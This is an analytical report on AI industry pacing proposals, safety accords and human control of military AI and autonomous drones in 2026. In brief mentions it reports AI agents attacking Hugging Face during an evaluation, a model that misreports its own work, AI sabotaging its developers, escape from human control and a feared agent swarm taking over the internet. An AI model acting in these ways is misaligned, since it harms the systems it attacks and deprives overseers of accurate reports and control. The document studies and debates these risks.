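On Saturday 12 September 2026, the heads of rival companies said publicly that they were in a trap and wanted to get out. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, and Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk's support was the most surprising, because he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown.

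In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explained that two developments had changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He also wrote that commercial incentives could make the risks worse by causing a race to the bottom.

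His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check whether the companies were keeping their promises. Anthropic committed to this alone. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. This would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

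| Company | What its leader said on 12 September | What followed by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Will admit outside evaluators, whatever others do | Began working with them, proposed principles for a law, released a new flagship model |
| OpenAI | Agrees on pacing, won't go public in 2026 | Cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, signed a voluntary accord, released GPT-6.2 Astra |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | "Dario is right" | Signed the accord |
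| Google | The direction is right, but the details need work | Signed the accord |

Anthropic's only unconditional commitment barely slows it down, because evaluators can sit in the office while the company trains its next model as fast as before. Slowing down would be a much bigger sacrifice, and Amodei made that depend on other people. This is what we would expect from the incentive version of the race argument. Martin also thinks the companies see a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage.

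Still, outside evaluators could help provide that assurance. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a credible promise to slow down can lead rivals to slow down too, and a promise is more credible when outsiders can check it. The evaluators have to be independent, though, and Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports doubts about whether some are too close to the industry. Mills adds that it was becoming harder to see how the companies' models reach their answers, which makes the models harder for anyone to check.

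Amodei also argued that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lead is nine months and American companies drop to half speed. They lose half a month of lead every month, so after a year and a half the lead is gone and they have gained nine months for safety work. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, which on these numbers would require a longer lead or Chinese cooperation. That may be why he wants both tighter export controls and talks with China.

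A government could stop companies from racing each other, but according to Amodei, they would still have to race China. Whether companies can slow down therefore depends partly on rivalry between states, even when nobody is building a weapon.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, their proposal would be shown to be a bid for regulation that suited them, or an election-season trick. The challenge was fair, and the companies have only partly met it. OpenAI has said that it will work with other developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support", and cancelling a model is a real sacrifice. But both companies released new flagship models in November.

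On 29 September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the terms binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." President Trump had already said he would not slow AI down.

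In November, pacing was still a proposal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, listed it among five principles for a future law, along with a speed limit to keep AI from completely taking over its own improvement. He rejected stopping or pausing as neither feasible nor desirable.

Amodei also described a competitive pressure that favours safety. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take much more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". The companies imitate a rival to attract scarce researchers, much as Waltz described states imitating each other to win wars.

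In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that this happens but doubts that the trade-off is a good one. He argues that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to lead the race on safety, and that it therefore draws its rivals into both races. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. Job candidates may also name a safety practice just to fit in, which would give other companies a false idea of what attracts staff. Amodei himself concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, so the Race to the Top can raise safety standards while leaving companies less time to meet them.

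Chinese companies also took steps on safety, although in September Berkowitz had seen no similar change in attitude in China. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, cites an analysis which found that only 3.6 percent of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026 came with a safety report from the developer. In the following weeks, Tencent published an 81-page report that included independent tests. DeepSeek commissioned outsiders to assess whether one of its models could escape human control, and Moonshot deliberately reduced the hacking abilities of its latest model. Thorbecke doubts that these steps will be enough, but they weaken the claim that American caution would simply hand the lead to rivals who take no precautions.

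### Explanations other than competition

To judge how much of this competition explains, it helps to imagine a developer with no rivals and ask what it would have done.

A developer without rivals would have had no use for OpenAI's clause about them, but it might well have dropped some of Anthropic's commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, stressed how much work the existing protections had taken and said that the highest security standards aren't currently possible. A monopoly would also abandon a rule it couldn't meet. Even without rivals, the old policy would also have given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because reaching one triggered expensive measures or even a pause.

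Changes in companies' beliefs about the dangers explain other revisions at least as well as competition does. In April 2025 OpenAI took persuasion off the list of dangers it tests for before a release and said it would deal with the problem through its terms of use. That looks like a judgement about which dangers are severe. Anthropic added a category for AI that might sabotage its own developers, which makes sense if the company had become more worried about sabotage. Every company could learn from the attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, so they could have reached similar conclusions without responding to each other.

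The companies may also have had self-interested reasons to slow down. Albergotti (2026) suggests in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions to build the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. The midterm elections were 51 days away and members of Congress were demanding action, so the companies might avoid harsher outside limits by limiting themselves. Karpf points out that the call to slow down came from the leading company, which had the most to gain if every company kept its place.

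Government pressure had also slowed some releases before any company proposed pacing. In mid-2026 officials pushed OpenAI and Meta to submit models for review, and Anthropic withdrew two models after the administration ordered it to cut off foreign users, according to Tech Brew. Altman reportedly told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model". These delays show that a government can slow competing companies, but they are weak evidence of how the companies would have acted without that pressure.

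Some failures that seem to result from competition are caused by haste. A laboratory that uses its AI to speed up its own research can move faster than its safety team can keep up with, even if it has no competitors. Similarly, El and Zou's models learned from what an audience liked, and a monopoly that rewarded its AI for each sale could teach it much the same habits.

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is ambiguous evidence that competition hasn't weakened safety rules. A developer with no rivals would probably have cancelled the model too, because few customers want an assistant that misreports its own work. The decision shows that competition didn't override OpenAI's caution when caution and product quality both favored cancelling. A harder test would be a model whose faults harmed only people who weren't its customers.

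## Has competition weakened human control in armed forces?

Armies publish far less about their safeguards than AI companies do. The United States is a partial exception, and its documents from 2026 contain a reason to hurry and a rule about human judgement. These documents can show whether fear of rivals has loosened the rules, but not whether armies lose if they keep people in control. The best evidence on that comes from the war in Ukraine.

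### "Speed wins"

In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, adopted a new AI strategy. In the six-page memorandum, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, orders the American armed forces to become "AI-first". He expects military AI to be a race "for the foreseeable future" and concludes that "speed wins". The phrase "AI arms race" appears only once, but most of the memorandum is based on that idea.

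Hegseth comes closest to Hendrycks's argument when he writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't estimate either risk or define "alignment", and in a memorandum about bureaucracy he might have meant agreement between offices. AI researchers use the word for how well a system's behaviour matches what people want from it. If Hegseth meant it in that sense, he is accepting some risk that the military's AI won't do what people intended, because he thinks moving too slowly is riskier.

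Hegseth also tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". Officials who follow this instruction will leave out the chance that no war comes, which in the earlier calculation about generals and extinction was a strong reason for a country at peace to be cautious.

Hegseth's list of "blockers" to eliminate includes testing, certification, contracting and hiring. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly may waive any requirement not set by statute. He also wants the armed forces to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers.

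Part of the plan deliberately sets up selection among AI projects. Small teams compete, officials rank projects by "speed and impact", and continued funding depends mostly on figures for usage and mission impact. Projects vary, the successful ones grow and the others lose funding, so the plan comes close to meeting Lewontin's conditions. In Boudry and Friederich's terms this is breeding, because officials choose the criteria. But none of the metrics Hegseth names measures how well people oversee the systems. A team that cut its review of each target from ten minutes to one would improve its cycle time. Only "mission impact" might reflect the mistakes reviewers then missed, depending on how officials define it.

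A memorandum shows what a department's leader wants, but troops may do something else. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has provided some evidence about practice. Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says the GAO reported in October that the Pentagon's AI projects, including weapons, don't always closely follow its own AI guidelines. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) says the Pentagon's AI oversight office was 70 percent understaffed and nearly half of its plan for responsible AI was unfinished. The main coordinating council had gone months without meeting.

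This fits the race argument, since the department was speeding up its use of AI while the people meant to supervise it fell behind. But large bureaucracies also leave plans unfinished when they face no competition, and the audit's figures don't distinguish between the two explanations.

### The rule on human judgement

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever the military uses these weapons.

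The requirement doesn't oblige a person to approve each strike, and the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, as an article in the American defence publication War on the Rocks points out. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level of judgement depends on the situation, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. An American weapon that chose its own targets could therefore comply with the directive, so introducing one wouldn't by itself show that the Pentagon had dropped the rule.

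The directive classifies weapons by what they may do without a person. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself once someone has activated it. If an operator monitors such a weapon and can stop it, the Pentagon calls it operator-supervised.

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. He also accused competitors of using AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" and promised that the United States would keep its own oversight rigorous. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 wording probably still applies.

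The presidential memorandum also requires military AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system and take corrective action. This covers much of what oversight means here, though a person could be able to correct a system after a strike without having had a chance to refuse the strike. Competition has given the White House a reason to go faster, but its written policy still keeps human control.

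The legal status of Directive 3000.09 is a weakness. It is departmental policy, and Hegseth's board can waive requirements that aren't in a statute. His memorandum neither explicitly extends that power to weapons policy nor excludes it.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put the human-judgement rule into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would require that people be able to intervene or shut weapons down, and that the Pentagon record how the weapons selected targets. It would also forbid any use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch. Democrats wrote most of this language, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it while also urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI. The senators evidently thought the United States could compete and still keep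 people in charge.

Enforcing a rule about weapons requires people to check them. The Department of War says in its summary of the directive that a weapon must have performed well "under realistic conditions". Much of that checking falls to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an office that Congress created in 1983 after complaints that weapons passed their tests and then failed in use. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to about 45 and end its contractor support. Those cuts still stand, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would reduce the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate's bill, meanwhile, would give the office more to test.

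Hegseth justified the staff cuts as a way to save money and remove duplicated work, so the cuts are weak evidence of the effects of racing. Eight months later he listed testing among the blockers, which is better evidence. Testing isn't the same as oversight, but a commander can't exercise much judgement over a weapon without knowing how it tends to fail.

### Drones in Ukraine

The American documents are evidence only of incentives, since slow target checks by officers have not yet led to an American defeat. Actual selection is happening in Ukraine, where both sides buy drones from many makers, copy what works and stop buying what doesn't. Ukrainian units have earned points for hits confirmed on video and spent them on drones of their choice in an online marketplace.

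Much of the selection pressure comes from jamming. The pilot of the most common kind of attack drone steers by watching video from an onboard camera. The video and the pilot's commands travel by radio, so a jammer near the target can block them in the last few hundred metres, causing the drone to miss or crash.

One solution is to let the drone finish the attack by itself. The pilot picks a target, the drone's software locks on to it, and the drone continues toward the target after losing the pilot's signal. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous guidance could raise the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. That summer the software company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year. That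 was enough for less than 1 percent of the roughly 4.5 million first-person-view drones Ukraine planned to buy in 2025, although other companies sold similar kits.

The other solution keeps the pilot in control throughout. The drone unwinds a very thin glass fibre that carries the pictures and commands, so radio jamming has no effect on it. Russia was the first to use these drones in large numbers, notably against Ukrainian supply routes in the Kursk region in the winter of 2024–25. In June 2025 Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, conceded that Russia had more of them and that theirs flew farther. By then Ukrainian companies were hurrying to catch up. Typical cables were 10 to 20 kilometres long.

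Jamming selected against radio links that the enemy could block, and it favoured two very different replacements. The pilot gives up control near the end of the flight with one, and has more reliable control than before with the other.

| Drone | What happens when the enemy jams the radio | What a person can still do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary radio drone | It often misses or crashes | Very little until the link returns | Easy to jam |
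| Radio drone with onboard guidance | It continues to the target the pilot picked | Nothing, if the link stays down | May lock on to the wrong object |
| Fibre-optic drone | Nothing | Steer it or call off the attack | The cable limits its range and can snag |
| Fully autonomous drone | Nothing | Decide where and when to launch it | Nobody checks the target |

Which kind of drone an army buys depends on price as well as hit rate. Suppose, with invented prices, that an ordinary drone costs $500, one with onboard guidance $700 and a fibre-optic one $1,000. Under heavy jamming, they hit 15, 75 and 60 percent of the time, respectively. Each hit then costs about $3,300 with ordinary drones, $930 with guided ones and $1,670 with fibre-optic ones. If the jamming stopped and ordinary drones hit 60 percent of the time, ordinary drones would become the cheapest, at about $830 a hit. Doing without the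 pilot would then no longer save money, even if nobody's views on human control had changed.

The same calculation also shows how selection could work against people. It includes hits and dollars but not attacks on the wrong target, so an army that bought drones on this basis would choose guided ones over fibre-optic ones even if the guided drones attacked the wrong target more often.

Fibre also can't replace autonomy everywhere. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small quadcopters. According to Just Security, operators still chose the final groups of targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their course after losing the signal, rank targets visually and detonate on impact. Distance is a bigger problem in the Pacific, where American forces expect to fight without reliable communications. War on the Rocks therefore calls autonomous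 weapons increasingly critical there.

A fibre-optic drone also needs a pilot for each flight. An army that wanted one soldier to send out ten drones at once would have a reason to reduce human control itself, even if every drone had a cable. This pressure would grow as drones became cheaper than the people who fly them.

Ukrainian intelligence says that the V2U, a drone Russia deployed in February 2025, can find, select and attack targets without an operator. It is usually harder to establish whether a weapon's users let it act this way. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* makes the usual earlier example, the 2020 drone attack in Libya, sound more certain than it is. The Turkish manufacturer, STM, disputes that its Kargu-2 drone acted autonomously there and says it designed the drone for a person to carry out precision strikes.

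### Why officers want weapons that obey

Officers have professional reasons to keep control, and competition strengthens some of them. A weapon that hits the wrong target wastes ammunition, may kill the army's own soldiers and can leave the enemy unharmed. A commander must also be able to call off an attack when the plan changes. Officers therefore have reason to check what even an obedient weapon is aiming at, which goes further than the argument for expecting armies to select obedient AI.

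Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger, argues in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) that a person should make lethal decisions in close ground combat, where civilians move unpredictably and the enemy hides among them. He draws on a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours in, his radio intercepts, snipers and machine-gun team all seemed to confirm that the enemy was closing in. He authorised his men to fire, and two Rangers were wounded because the location was wrong. Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are less confusing.

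Ramos's example is an odd one for his conclusion, because a person made the mistake. He accepts that AI might have prevented it by flagging contradictions between the reports. But he wants a person to make the decision with information from AI, and the person in this example at least took responsibility at once. His argument would be stronger with figures comparing the mistakes made by people, machines and the two together in similar fighting.

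Some armies do limit what their weapons do without an operator, even when the weapons could do more. The Altius drone, made by the American arms company Anduril, can find and track targets by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to decide whether it attacked. That supports the argument from command, though Just Security warns that arms companies tend to describe their products in whatever terms win contracts.

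Missile defence is the clearest case in which the need for speed outweighs the argument for human control. A missile flying at one kilometre per second and first seen 25 kilometres away arrives in 25 seconds. If ten arrive together and an officer needs ten seconds to check each one, the officer can check only two before they hit. Armed forces have long used automatic modes against such attacks, and the 2023 directive exempts some operator-supervised defences from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need.

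The speed of those defences can also lead to deadly mistakes. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The crews had only moments to question the system's output. According to the argument from command, armies should avoid such failures, yet no army gave up automated missile defence, because a person working unaided would let too many missiles through.

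Missile defence only partly fits the race argument. Defenders must respond before the missile hits, and they would face that deadline even if the enemy's own officers checked every launch carefully. The argument fits attack planning better, since planners face no incoming missile and hurry mainly because the other side may decide first. One of Hegseth's projects would use AI agents from campaign planning through to the strike. Just Security sees the war in Iran as evidence that AI already automates or advises on steps before and after a weapon fires. A directive written about weapons may not cover software that only recommends targets, even if a tired officer accepts nearly every recommendation.

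### Where the two races meet

Hegseth writes that the "accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" fuels the military race. His 30-day deadline ties the armed forces to the companies' release schedules, so company safety frameworks affect soldiers as well as customers. If companies shorten their testing to beat each other, the Pentagon will receive models that have been tested less and have a month or less to find problems the companies missed.

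AI companies have become more willing to do military work. In January 2024, OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept a rule against using its models to develop weapons. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, after thousands of employees protested against its work on drone footage for the Pentagon. When it dropped that promise in February 2025, Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote about a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead.

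Google's explanation supports the race argument, but the competition it named was mostly between countries. Either company could also have kept its ban and easily survived without the military contracts. In mid-2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI was then taking in about $10 billion a year, so its contract was worth at most about 2 percent of one year's revenue.

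Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon but refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In his memorandum, Hegseth called for models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military uses, and told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts within 180 days. After the two sides failed to agree in February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk.

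The Pentagon more often applies the "supply-chain risk" label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). In August a federal judge in California found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*).

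In early September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist of Anthropic despite comments by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described the administration as not entirely aligned on the company. On 25 September, in a separate case, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The court found "ample support" for the label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

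This appears to fit the race argument, though the change may be smaller than replacing a cautious supplier with a careless one. Anthropic, which had stricter limits, lost its place, and within hours of the break in February OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. But it accepted all lawful uses and relied more on existing law to set the limits, whereas Anthropic wanted to set them itself. The Pentagon may therefore have chosen a supplier that was more willing to let the government interpret the limits.

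Anthropic lost because one buyer excluded it by order, not because its models performed worse in the field. In a market with many customers, a company that loses one over a principle can gain another, and Anthropic was leading the commercial race in the same month that it lost in court. A military supplier has far fewer alternatives if its own government won't buy, so a single official can do more in a day to determine which suppliers remain than years of competition might.

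The government has a serious argument that if a company can switch off or restrict a weapon during a war, people whom nobody elected have a veto over the armed forces. In NSPM-11, Trump requires contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the forces depend on without the government's approval. Soldiers, commanders and courts could still restrain the system's use. But removing the company's veto removes one group of people who could refuse, and they may understand the model's faults better than anyone in the Pentagon.

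How far this will go depends on how officials read the order. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reads it as requiring the government to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit its use of their products. The text is a little narrower, applying to companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the policy, and department heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for "operational imperatives". A cautious supplier with a much better model might therefore keep its contract for a while, since competition also gives armies a reason to keep using the best technology.

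### The decision in Geneva

An agreement between states could relieve the competitive pressure on all of them. Governments took a first step towards one on 21 November 2026, when the 128 states at five-day UN talks in Geneva agreed to start drafting an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). The UN had earlier hoped to conclude a binding treaty by 2026.

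Reuters reported in The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws called the result "disappointing" but said it could have been much worse. The division roughly fits the race argument, since the states with the most advanced weapons have the most to lose by accepting limits. But countries could also oppose new rules because they sell weapons or think the existing laws of war are enough, so their opposition alone doesn't show that fear of falling behind was the reason.

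The governments left open whether the instrument will be binding. They also have not yet agreed on which weapons it covers, and this has held up the talks for years. An example from Just Security shows why agreement is difficult. An officer approves a drone attack on a particular formation of enemy tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for them one by one, it is unclear whether the officer or the drones selected those targets.
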